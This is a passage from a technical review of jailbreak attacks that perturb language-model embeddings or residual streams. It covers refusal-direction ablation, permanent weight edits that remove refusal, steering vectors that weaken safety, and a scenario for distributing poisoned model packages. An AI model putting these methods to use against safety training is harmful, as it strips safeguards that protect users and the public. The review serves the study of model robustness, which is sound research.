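In practice, the attacks moved the embeddings only a short distance. After every attack, the nearest token to each altered vector was still the original token, so rounding gave back the original prompt. This confirms that a vector can change what the model does and still round to its original token. Defences that look for strange text at the end of a prompt would miss such an attack.

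PEO makes up to four passes over each request. If the reply contains a refusal phrase, the next pass starts again from the original embeddings with the longer target, which commits the model to a heading or a list. Li and colleagues tested the method on four models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, including Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They counted an attack as successful only if GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both judged the full reply harmful. PEO succeeded on 72% to 79% of AdvBench requests and 38% to 50% of HarmBench requests, more than any of the three attacks they compared it with, including the one from *Soft Prompt Threats*. The gap between benchmarks seems to come mainly from the requests, since PEO failed on all four models for 36% of HarmBench requests, compared with 5% of AdvBench requests.

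Li and colleagues suggest that changing existing embeddings, as PEO does, works better than appending new ones, as the *Soft Prompt Threats* attack does. Their results don't settle this, because PEO had up to four passes and *Soft Prompt Threats* had one. After a single pass, PEO had a lower success rate, measured by refusal phrases, on three of the four models on both benchmarks. On Llama-2-7B with AdvBench, it scored 22% against 41%, and reached 60% only with the later passes.

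Checking replies for refusal phrases is a poor measure of attack success. The *Soft Prompt Threats* attack on Llama-3.2 scored 83% by this measure but 18% with the judges. PEO on Qwen3 scored 39% by this measure but 73% with the judges, because many harmful replies also contained words such as "illegal". Li and colleagues report pass-by-pass results only by this measure, so their paper doesn't show how the judges would have scored a single pass of PEO. The later passes also add both new targets and extra attempts, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

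### Searching one coordinate at a time

Yuan and colleagues' Search-based Embedding Poisoning (SEP) does not use gradients. GPT-4o picks out the words that make a request harmful, and SEP changes one coordinate of their embeddings. The method grew out of an experiment on Llama-2-7B with ten harmful requests, in which the researchers slowly increased the change to a randomly chosen coordinate. The model still refused after small changes and gave off-topic or unreadable replies after large ones. At intermediate sizes, some replies answered the harmful request.

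SEP searches for that band. It doubles the change until the replies drift off topic, narrows the interval by repeated halving, and then tries evenly spaced values inside it. If nothing works, it moves to another random coordinate, up to 20. On 150 requests and six models, SEP's ASR averaged 96.43%, with 100% on Llama-2-7B. It needed about 42 queries per request on average, ranging from 8 for Vicuna-13B to 167 for Gemma-7B.

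The choice of coordinate seemed to matter little. For every model except Gemma, the attack succeeded on more than 70% of the requests with the first coordinate tried. In the early image results, by contrast, only a few directions worked.

The design probably inflates the success rate, because the same classifiers decide both when the search stops and whether the attack succeeded. A single false positive therefore ends the search and counts as a success. Yuan and colleagues cite a false positive rate of 4% for the last classifier. Given forty independent harmless replies, it would pass at least one with probability $1 - 0.96^{40}$, or about 80%. The true effect must be much smaller, because two earlier classifiers first remove refusals and off-topic replies, but a judge not used in the search would have settled the question.

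The other is randomness in the replies. Yuan and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, at which the software picks tokens according to the model's probabilities, so a model may comply on the tenth attempt without any perturbation. When they removed the randomness by setting the temperature to 0, successful changes were larger on average in five of the six models, and nearly a hundred times larger in Vicuna. Some of the tiny changes that succeeded at temperature 1 may therefore have done very little, but it is hard to say how many without repeating the requests without any perturbation.

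The word "poisoning" refers to how an attacker might use the method. The attacker computes perturbations in advance for a list of harmful requests, adds a small program that applies them whenever a user types a listed request, and uploads the package to a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face. The weights are unchanged, so scanning them reveals nothing. However, anyone who reads the code can find the added program, and it works only for requests the attacker anticipated.

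### A linear map away from refusal

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation*, a paper with several of the same authors, try to identify the part of an embedding that leads to refusal. They wrote a sentence asking for a tutorial, with one blank, and collected 50 words that made Llama-2-7B-Chat refuse and 50 that didn't, such as "cake" and "bike". They then fitted a plane between the two groups of embeddings, after reducing these from 4,096 coordinates to 50. The signed distance of a word $x$ from the plane is

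$$d(x) = \frac{w^\top x + b}{\|w\|}.$$

Words that triggered refusal had an average distance of +0.133 from the plane, and the others averaged −0.110. The plane classified 97.5% of the words correctly. Zhang and colleagues observed consistent refusal above +0.025, full compliance below −0.025, and replies that varied with context in between.

The ETTA attack applies a linear transformation to the embeddings that shrinks the components associated with refusal, using a classifier to guide how much to shrink them. On AdvBench, it had an average attack success rate of 88.61% over five models and took 1.92 minutes per attack. It also reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 7.77% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 5.63% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

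The attack seems to work, but the evidence for a "toxicity" feature is weaker than the 97.5% figure suggests, because 100 points in 50 dimensions are easy to separate. If the points are in general position and labeled at random, a plane can separate the two labels perfectly more than half the time. A clustering method that didn't use the labels recovered nearly the same two groups from only three dimensions, which is better evidence. But words for crimes and weapons would differ from words for food and bicycles in almost any language model, including one with no safety training. Comparing the embeddings with those of such a model would show whether the plane is related to refusal or only separates topics.

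### Random noise

If a random coordinate will do, perhaps the attacker doesn't need to search at all. Dubey and colleagues add independent Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the prompt's embeddings, so that the model receives

$$E + Z, \qquad Z_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Perturbed Embedding Vectors (PEV) draws new noise and tries again whenever the reply is useless. It uses no gradient and no target opening. Claude Opus 4.6 classified the replies as safe, unsafe or degenerate, and the researchers then read every reply marked unsafe. PEV eventually got unsafe replies to all 100 JailbreakBench requests from all six models, which have between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters.

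Repeated attempts alone can break a model, since the software samples its words at random. Dubey and colleagues ran the necessary control, asking each model every question 20 times without noise:

| Model | Requests broken in 20 runs, no noise | Requests broken in 20 runs, with noise | Mean runs to first success, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13% | 93% | 9.0 |
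| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 100% | 1.7 |
| GLM-4-9B | 56% | 100% | 1.4 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97% | 100% | 1.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 100% | 1.6 |

Repeated sampling alone broke 48% of the requests on average, nearly half of the headline result. Mistral and SmolLM3 raise that average because they hardly refuse anything over 20 attempts, so we can learn almost nothing about noise from them. On Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Phi-4-mini, repetition accounts for 8 to 16 percentage points and noise for another 80 to 92. On Llama-3.1, the first success came after fewer than two runs on average, which repetition can't explain.

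Qwen2.5 reached its perfect score only because Dubey and colleagues allowed up to 160 runs for its last seven requests, and they report no control with that many runs. They also chose the noise level for each model by trying several on a sample of harmful requests. Their judge counted partial answers as unsafe, and some of the requests are fairly mild. One table lists eight requests that succeeded only with noise, and seven of them ask for personalised medical or investment advice.

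Whether an attacker needs gradients depends on how large the perturbation may be. If the loss were linear near the prompt, a gradient step would be $\sqrt{N}$ times as effective as random noise of the same length, where $N$ is the number of coordinates, just as it is for a linear image classifier. For a twenty-token prompt with 81,920 coordinates, that factor would be about 286. Picking the best of twenty random draws would roughly double the effect of the noise, reducing the factor to about 150.

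Noise makes up for this by being large. On Llama-3.1 it was about twice as long as the prompt's own embeddings, and across the six models it ranged from 6% to 240% of their length. The bounded attacks that Xhonneux and colleagues trained against stayed between 5% and 10% of the average embedding's length. Gradients still work better for an attacker who has to keep the perturbation small or wants particular words in the reply. An attacker who only wants one model to answer one question, and can read a few bad replies first, apparently doesn't need gradients, at least with models of this size.

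The linear picture can't fully explain the effects of perturbations this large. A simpler account is that noise damages the input in general, and that refusal breaks down before comprehension does. This fits the results of both gradient-free attacks. As Dubey and colleagues increased the noise, the share of unsafe replies rose to a peak and then fell, and more of the replies became degenerate. Yuan and colleagues changed a single coordinate and saw the same order, from refusal to harmful answers to nonsense. An attack would then need no special direction, only enough damage that the model stops refusing but still understands the request. Measuring how well a model answers harmless questions under the same perturbation would test this directly. Yuan and colleagues report that SEP preserves performance on harmless tasks, but Dubey and colleagues report no such test for noise.

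## Attacks on the residual stream

Working inside the network rather than at its input makes it easier to study whether refusal depends on a particular direction or fails under any large enough disturbance. Researchers can record the residual stream while a model reads harmful and harmless requests, find where the recordings differ, and then change the stream to see how refusal is affected.

They intervene in three ways. An attacker can use gradients to compute a perturbation $\delta$ that produces one particular output. A steering vector $v$ is fixed in advance, and the attacker adds it regardless of the prompt. Directional ablation deletes the stream's component along a direction $r$ of length 1, so the size of the change depends on how much of $r$ was there:

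$$h' = h + \delta \ \text{(optimised)}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v \ \text{(steering)}, \qquad h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r \ \text{(ablation)}.$$

An optimised perturbation mainly measures how much control an attacker can have. Steering and ablation reveal more about refusal, because the same vector has to work on prompts that were not used to choose it.

### How many tokens one vector can dictate

Fort measured how much control an optimised perturbation gives. His detailed experiments perturb only the embeddings. He notes that perturbing later layers worked equally well, but gives no figures. Each trial used one random string of tokens as the prompt and another as the target. A trial succeeded only if the model's most probable next token matched the target at every position.

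The longest target that he could force half the time followed a simple relation:

$$t_{\max} = \kappa\,\frac{f a}{n}.$$

The attacker controls a fraction $f$ of the coordinates at each of $a$ positions, and the same perturbation must work on $n$ prompts, each with its own target. The constant $\kappa$, which Fort calls the attack multiplier, is the number of tokens the attacker can force by controlling all the coordinates at one position. For the smallest Pythia model, $\kappa$ is about 24. An attacker who controls half the coordinates at four positions should therefore be able to force about 48 tokens, or 24 on each of two prompts.

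| Model | Coordinates per vector ($d$) | Tokens dictated per vector ($\kappa$) | Coordinates per token ($d/\kappa$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 14.6 |
| Phi-1 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 42.8 | 47.9 |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.0 |
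| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 24.4 |

Fort explains these results by a mismatch of dimensions. An image classifier may take in about 150,000 numbers and choose among 1,000 labels, so regions belonging to many different labels can lie close to any given image. With a language model, an experimenter can reverse the imbalance by making the target longer. If the surplus of input dimensions causes the vulnerability, control should run out once the target is long enough, and the limit should rise in proportion to the number of coordinates under attack. In bits, the prediction is

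$$\kappa = \frac{d\,p}{\chi \log_2 V},$$

where $p$ is the number of bits per coordinate (16 here), $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $\chi$, the attack resistance, is the number of input bits needed to fix one output bit. Across the Pythia models, $\chi$ lay between 15 and 25.

Part of this follows from the number of bits in a vector. A vector of 2,048 sixteen-bit numbers doesn't hold enough bits to select more than about 2,100 tokens in any model, so a ceiling proportional to $d$ is unavoidable. Pythia-1.4B came within a factor of about 16 of that ceiling, which is the more interesting result. Dimension also doesn't fully explain the differences between models. Phi-1 has vectors of the same size as Pythia-1.4B, but each controlled only a third as many tokens, and the largest Pythia model was harder to control than the next largest.

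Fort also tried replacing tokens in Pythia-70M. He needed about eight input tokens to force one output token, compared with roughly a twenty-fourth of a vector. However, the token attack was more efficient per bit, with a resistance of about 8, against 22 for the vector attack. Vectors give more control only because they carry far more bits. The token search was greedy and may have missed better combinations, so the real gap in efficiency could be larger.

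Distance between the attacked vector and the output gave little protection. In the same small model, placing up to 100 unperturbed tokens between them made no visible difference to the attack. With 2,000 tokens in between, perturbing one vector could still control about eight output tokens.

Fort didn't test refusal, but his relation suggests that a jailbreak needs little of this control. If a compliant opening is no harder to force than random tokens, forcing ten tokens would take about 160 of the 2,048 coordinates at a single position in Pythia-1.4B. An attack that can change far more coordinates than it needs can succeed without revealing anything about how the model decides to refuse.

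### Finding and removing a refusal direction

To study that decision, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the residual stream on harmful and harmless requests. They averaged the vectors for 128 requests of each kind, at the same layer and token position, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h(x).$$

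Calculating this difference of means requires no gradients or examples of harmful answers. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to individual requests and keeps what separates the two groups. The researchers calculated a candidate vector for every layer at each position in the fixed markers that follow a user's request. They used 32 further requests of each kind to choose the vector that best suppressed refusal when removed and caused it when added, while otherwise changing the model's behaviour as little as possible.

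To remove the chosen direction, they first scale it to length 1 and then delete the stream's component along it. With only two coordinates, let $h = (3, 1)$ and $r = (0.6, 0.8)$. The component of $h$ along $r$ is

$$h \cdot r = 3 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2.6,$$

and removing it gives

$$h' = (3, 1) - 2.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, -1.08).$$

The new vector has no component along $r$, since $1.44 \times 0.6 - 1.08 \times 0.8 = 0$, and its component perpendicular to $r$ is unchanged.

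Subtracting the fixed vector $2.6r$ would have had the same effect on this $h$, but not on other vectors. For example, $(1, 0)$ has a component of only 0.6 along $r$, so subtracting $2.6r$ would leave a component of $-2.0$, while ablation would leave zero. Arditi and colleagues ablate the direction at every layer and token position, because a later layer could otherwise write it back into the stream. To induce refusal, they add the original, unscaled difference of means at the layer it came from.

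They tested both interventions on 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Ablation lowered the refusal rates and led the models to produce unsafe replies. Addition made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

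An attacker can also make the ablation permanent. Each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream is replaced by

$$W' = W - r r^\top W,$$

after which no layer can write anything along $r$. This is mathematically equivalent to ablation while the model runs. Arditi and colleagues used it to measure attack success on 159 HarmBench behaviours, with and without the default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message.

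| Model | ASR with no attack | ASR after removal, default system prompt | ASR after removal, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The last column matters most for open-weight models, because anyone running the weights can leave out the system prompt. But the baselines all include that prompt, and an unmodified Llama 2 might refuse less without it, so the column doesn't separate the effect of the attack from the effect of removing the prompt.

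The results in the middle column count against the claim that refusal depends on one direction. With its usual system prompt, Llama-2 70B complied with only 4.4% of the requests even after the attackers deleted the direction, so something else in the model was apparently still preventing harmful replies. The Llama 2 prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further analysis by Arditi and colleagues suggests that its content doesn't fully explain the difference between the two families.

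### Refusal in several dimensions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for other directions with the same effect. They start from a random vector and improve it by gradient descent on three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{ablate}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{add}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

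The ablation loss is low when the model answers harmful requests with the direction removed, and the addition loss is low when it refuses harmless requests with the direction added. The retention loss penalises any change that ablation makes to the model's answers to harmless requests.

On Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, directions optimised this way were about as good as the difference of means for jailbreaking by ablation, and on average better when the attacker subtracted them. Ablating the optimised directions also lowered the TruthfulQA scores of seven models by less, an average of 3.1 points compared with 5.6 for the difference of means. So some of the harm done by removing the difference of means came from its imprecision rather than from the loss of refusal.

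The same method can search for a whole region of directions. For perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$, the region is the cone

$$\Big\{\textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i b_i : \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\}, \quad \text{excluding zero},$$

and the optimiser tries to make every direction in it control refusal. Take $b_1 = (1, 0)$ and $b_2 = (0, 1)$. The direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ from the worked example lies inside their cone, but removing it from $(3, 1)$ still leaves a component of 1.44 along $b_1$. In a model with such a cone, deleting one direction therefore need not clear the stream of everything that can produce refusal.

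Perpendicular directions can still affect each other because later layers are nonlinear, so deleting one direction may change how much those layers write along another. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that remain unaffected when an attacker intervenes on the others, and found several.

These results contradict the claim that the refusal direction is unique. They are consistent with the finding that removing one direction can disable refusal, since a process with several necessary parts stops when any one of them is missing. The model may not use all of the optimised directions in ordinary operation, because gradient descent can find a new way to suppress a behaviour as well as the usual one. Requiring each direction to induce refusal too makes this less likely. The search also wasn't completely independent of the earlier method, because Wollschläger and colleagues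 used the difference of means to generate the optimiser's target texts.

Models also refuse for different reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because a request is unsafe, underspecified or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differ, though those for safety and content policy are closer to one another than to the rest. Steering along any of them still produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, and ablation left other refusal components in place. The paper attributes this to a core shared by all kinds of refusal, plus features specific to each kind that influence the style of the reply.

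### Steering that was not aimed at refusal

Developers also use steering vectors for ordinary purposes, such as making a model more helpful or getting it to follow a format. If refusal shares dimensions with those behaviours, these vectors could weaken refusal by accident.

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two such vectors on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B. The compliance vector was meant to reduce unnecessary refusals, and the other to make the model reply in JSON. The researchers built both from harmless instructions and then sent the steered models 400 harmful HarmBench requests. With the compliance vector, Llama-3's ASR rose from 2% to 38.5%, while its refusals of harmless requests fell only from 2% to 0%.

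The compliance vector's interference with refusal, however, was hardly accidental. Xiong and colleagues made the vector by contrasting refusing and complying replies to harmless instructions, finding the direction that separates them, and reversing it. In effect, they computed a refusal direction and steered against it, although their training data was harmless and their purpose innocent.

The JSON vector $u$ is a better test, because it comes from the difference between prompts with and without a formatting instruction. The intervention sets the stream's component along $u$ to $\bar z$, its average value when the prompt asks for JSON:

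$$h' = h + (\bar z - h \cdot u)\,u.$$

Directional ablation is the special case $\bar z = 0$. On Llama-2, JSON steering increased the share of valid JSON replies from 61% to 74% and the attack success rate on direct harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%.

Each vector also made text attacks more effective. Against Llama-2, an automated attack that rewrites requests succeeded 77% of the time without steering, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. Two other automated attacks showed smaller changes, but Xiong and colleagues tried them on only 50 requests, so one increase from 10% to 14% was just two extra successes.

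Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of behaviours in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They built nine steering vectors from pairs of multiple-choice answers, one showing a trait and the other its opposite. The traits included sycophancy, openness, hallucination and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. They applied the vectors to Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and tested the steered models on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench.

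Without any jailbreak, steering usually changed the ASR by less than 15 percentage points. Among the exceptions, a vector for self-awareness raised Qwen 14B's ASR from 4% to 42%, and to 80% when combined with a simple text attack. Across all tests, the changes ranged from an increase of 57 points to a decrease of 50. The direction of the change was often hard to guess from the trait. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made models easier to jailbreak, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AIs made them harder to jailbreak.

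Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, derived a steering vector from a narrow harmful behavior, writing insecure code. Betley and colleagues had found that fine-tuning a model on this task could make it behave badly on unrelated topics, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code and ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same prompts. They averaged the differences between the two versions' activations and added the result to the original model's activations while it read the prompt and wrote the first few tokens of its reply.

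They measured the share of harmful requests that received a harmful and coherent answer, using 313 requests from StrongREJECT and 300 from HEx-PHI. The table lists the StrongREJECT figure first.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% / 0.3% | 11.5% / 21.7% | 18.2% / 27.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% / 0.0% | 13.4% / 26.3% | 19.8% / 39.7% |
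| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% / 0.0% | 19.8% / 28.7% | 23.3% / 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6% / 4.3% | 21.7% / 32.7% | 57.5% / 62.0% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9% / 2.7% | 1.9% / 6.7% | 11.2% / 15.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2% / 4.3% | 0.6% / 8.0% | 20.4% / 34.0% |

Steering had a larger effect than fine-tuning in every model on both benchmarks. The exact sizes are less certain, because the StrongREJECT result for Qwen3.5-27B is 23.3% in the main comparison and 33.6% in a later study of where to inject the vector, though the two tests appear to be the same.

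The term "misalignment" also covers more than Cao and colleagues measured. In the original work on emergent misalignment, models could still refuse direct harmful requests while giving disturbing answers to open-ended questions. Cao and colleagues tested direct requests, so their main result is that a vector learned from insecure code weakens refusal on many unrelated topics.

### Specific mechanism or general damage

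These vectors could weaken refusal because they oppose the directions that produce it, or because any large enough change disturbs the model and refusal is among the first behaviors to fail. Cao and colleagues cite evidence for the second explanation from *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025), which tested random vectors and features found by sparse autoencoders, networks that decompose activations into simpler parts. Both could increase compliance with harmful requests. A random vector has almost no component along any given direction, so the refusal direction alone can't easily explain the effect of random vectors.

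Reversing a steering vector is a simple way to test whether it weakens refusal through general damage to the model. Because $v$ and $-v$ have the same length, general damage should weaken refusal in both cases, whereas a vector that opposes refusal should strengthen it when reversed. Li, Fastowski and colleagues found that reversing a vector approximately reversed its effect on the ASR, so vectors that had raised it now lowered it, and vice versa. General damage doesn't explain why a model would become harder to jailbreak.

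They also measured how closely each vector pointed along the refusal direction. When combined with a text attack that dictates the opening sentence, vectors pointing against refusal raised the ASR and those pointing along it lowered it, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. The correlation was 0.15 in Qwen 3B, but steering hardly changed that model's ASR under this attack. The correlations are less precise than they look because each is based on only nine vectors, though similar ones appeared with a different text attack and with no text attack.

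A correlation this strong might suggest that the refusal component does most of the work. To check, the researchers removed it from each steering vector before adding the vector to the stream:

$$v_\perp = v - (v \cdot r)\,r.$$

The average change in ASR shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. For Qwen 14B under the opening-sentence attack, the change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. Removing the component that was supposed to explain the effect therefore left most of it in place. Li, Fastowski and colleagues suggest that the remaining vector acts on other refusal dimensions, or that later layers rebuild the missing component. Both are plausible given the work on cones, but this experiment directly supports only a modest role for the single direction.

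As a different control, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on secure code and computed a steering vector in the same way. Adding this vector produced no harmful answers on either benchmark, and all but one of the 613 replies were coherent. Computing and adding a vector by this method is therefore not enough to break refusal.

They didn't scale the two vectors to the same length. If training on secure code changed the activations less, its vector would be shorter and might have less effect for that reason alone. Another of their experiments partly addresses this problem by restricting the insecure-code vector to a few dimensions while keeping its original length. With one dimension, the vector produced no coherent harmful answers to the 313 StrongREJECT requests, and with ten it produced 42. Length alone was apparently not enough, although a zero on this measure can also mean that the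 replies were incoherent.

A model that gives no harmful answers may be incoherent rather than safe. Cao and colleagues varied the strength of the insecure-code vector. At the weakest setting, 313 replies were coherent, and one of those was harmful. At an intermediate setting, the model gave coherent harmful answers to 37% of the requests. At the strongest, only four replies were coherent, and none of those was harmful. Random noise in the embeddings had produced the same progression from refusal to harmful answers to nonsense, so the progression alone can't show whether a perturbation has a specific effect or causes general damage.

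Tests of ordinary ability can help if they are sensitive enough. Li, Fastowski and colleagues report that steering barely affected scores on MMLU and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, but Llama-2's MMLU score fell by as much as 8.5 points and Qwen 7B's rose by as much as 12.3. Gemma scored 22% with and without steering, which is below the 25% expected from guessing, so its score could hardly show damage. Each of the four Qwen models had exactly the same TriviaQA score under every steering condition, which would be surprising if the steering was active during the test.

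Another test is whether a model still represents a request as harmful when it stops refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. A jailbroken model could still represent a request as harmful while answering it. This favours the explanation that the jailbreak suppresses refusal specifically, since general damage to the model would probably degrade both directions.

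Xiong and colleagues instead argue that their steering vectors make the model represent harmful requests as harmless, because about 60% of the requests crossed to the harmless side of a two-dimensional plot. The plot comes from t-SNE, which keeps similar points together but distorts the distances and directions between groups, so a boundary drawn on it is weak evidence. Their measurements of the output are more informative. Steering changed the token probabilities most in the first few tokens of the reply, as one would expect if safety training mainly affects how replies begin.

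The two explanations may apply at different sizes of perturbation. In a stream with 4,096 coordinates, a random vector's component along a given direction is typically $1/\sqrt{4{,}096}$, or about 1.6%, of its length. A steering vector with a cosine of −0.3 to the refusal direction has a component against refusal equal to 30% of its length. The random vector would have to be about 19 times as long to have an equally large component, and half the time that component would point toward refusal. A vector that long would also disturb much else, so a random vector that breaks refusal probably does so mostly through general damage. The sign reversals are much harder to explain by general damage.

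## Continuous attacks compared with attacks made of text

An attacker can type a text attack into any chat window, but text attacks are harder to find because every position has to hold a whole token. In published comparisons, continuous attacks usually succeed more often and work faster, but the margins vary widely depending on how the researchers measured success and speed.

### Searching over tokens

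*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Like the embedding attack, GCG appends a suffix to the request and tries to make an affirmative opening likely. Testing every way to change one token of a twenty-token suffix would take about 2.6 million runs of a Llama 3 model, so GCG uses the gradient to choose which changes to test.

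Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$. Replacing token $a$ at that position with token $b$ changes the loss by roughly

$$L(b) - L(a) \approx (E_b - E_a)^\top g_i,$$

where $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the two tokens' embeddings. One backward pass gives $g_i$ at every position, and multiplying by the embedding table then scores all 2.6 million swaps at once. GCG samples from the most promising swaps, runs the model on each resulting suffix, keeps the one with the lowest loss and repeats.

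The test runs are necessary because the approximation holds only close to $E_a$, and other tokens are usually not close. Imagine a language with two tokens, whose embeddings are the numbers 0 and 1, and a three-token suffix with the loss

$$L(v) = (v_1 + v_2 + v_3 - 1)^2.$$

At (0, 0, 0) the loss is 1 and the gradient at each position is −2. The approximation therefore predicts that changing one token from 0 to 1 will lower the loss by 2, to an impossible −1. Running the model with that change gives a loss of 0. The swap is still a good one, and only the predicted size of its effect is wrong, but in a real model the gradient can also rank the swaps wrongly.

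A GCG step requires one backward pass and many forward passes, whereas a step of the embedding attack requires only one of each. The GCG step changes a single token, while the embedding step moves all the vectors.

GCG was still a large advance. Schwinn and colleagues recount that earlier text attacks had worked well on older models such as BERT but had only trivial success against chat models like Llama 2. The early success rates for GCG need some caution, though, because any reply without a listed refusal phrase counted as a success, including gibberish. The list in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which follows Zou and colleagues, even includes "OpenAI" and "Hello!". In tests by Li and colleagues, one GCG suffix made Vicuna repeat "xd" for 256 tokens. Over 520 AdvBench requests, GCG's success rate on Vicuna was 81% when measured by refusal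 phrases and 29% when two judges had to agree that the reply was harmful.

### Success and cost

Schwinn and colleagues compared their embedding attack with four text attacks on HarmBench's standard behaviours. They ran GCG, AutoDAN, which improves handwritten jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target's replies. The fourth, an adaptive attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues, starts from a template that a person has to design for each model. They had no template for the two circuit-breaker models (CB in the table).

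| Model | GCG and PAIR (lower / higher) | AutoDAN | Adaptive | Embedding | Seconds, text attacks | Seconds, embedding attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 65.5% / 89.5% | 89.5% | 100% | 100% | 213 to 2,036 | 1.2 |
| Mistral | 61.0% / 87.5% | 93.0% | 100% | 100% | 231 to 2,216 | 1.1 |
| Llama 2 | 7.5% / 34.5% | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 223 to 1,996 | 1.2 |
| Mistral-CB | 11.2% / 23.3% | 0.0% | – | 100% | 243 to 1,337 | 1.3 |
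| Llama3-CB | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% | – | 100% | 256 to 1,405 | 1.4 |

On these figures, the embedding attack was about 180 to 2,000 times as fast as the text attacks. Its advantage in success rate was less consistent. On Vicuna and Mistral, every text attack worked on most requests, and the adaptive attack matched the embedding attack on all three models for which it had a template. Text can therefore fully break Llama 2 too, though this takes some human effort and half an hour of computing. The two kinds of attack differ clearly in success only on the circuit-breaker models, for which there is no result for the strongest text attack.

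The way success is counted also favours the embedding attack. The 100% is a cumulative ASR over twenty checks, each with the affirmative opening supplied. The text attacks used the settings from their original papers, and the paper reporting the comparison doesn't mention giving them twenty checks or a supplied opening.

It is also unclear what the reported times cover. Schwinn and colleagues call them average compute time, but they are very unlikely to have timed full runs, because the circuit-breaker models were given ten times as many steps as the others and the time rose only from about 1.2 seconds to about 1.35. More likely, the figure covers the roughly nine steps the attack needed on average to get an affirmative response. The times for the text attacks look more like those of fixed-length runs. AutoDAN, for example, took 213 seconds on Vicuna, where it usually succeeded, and 256 on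 Llama3-CB, where it never did.

If nine steps take 1.2 seconds, a full run on Llama 2 would take about 27 seconds, which is still eight times as fast as the quickest text attack. On the circuit-breaker models, it would take about five minutes, roughly as long as the quickest text attacks, which failed. The embedding attack certainly takes less compute per step and probably much less overall. The thousandfold difference implied by the table seems to compare different things.

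Two later papers tested both kinds of attack under the same judge. For the text attack, Li and colleagues used nanoGCG, a version of GCG that attacks one request at a time. Dubey and colleagues used $\mathcal{I}$-GCG, a 2025 improvement on GCG by Jia and colleagues that draws on a large collection of target openings and can change several tokens in one step. Both papers used the embedding attack from *Soft Prompt Threats*.

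| Model | Requests | Text attack | Embedding attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | AdvBench | 29% (nanoGCG) | 46% |
| Llama-2-7B | AdvBench | 38% (nanoGCG) | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | AdvBench | 8% (nanoGCG) | 18% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AdvBench | 23% (nanoGCG) | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | JailbreakBench | 44% ($\mathcal{I}$-GCG) | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | JailbreakBench | 78% ($\mathcal{I}$-GCG) | 95% |
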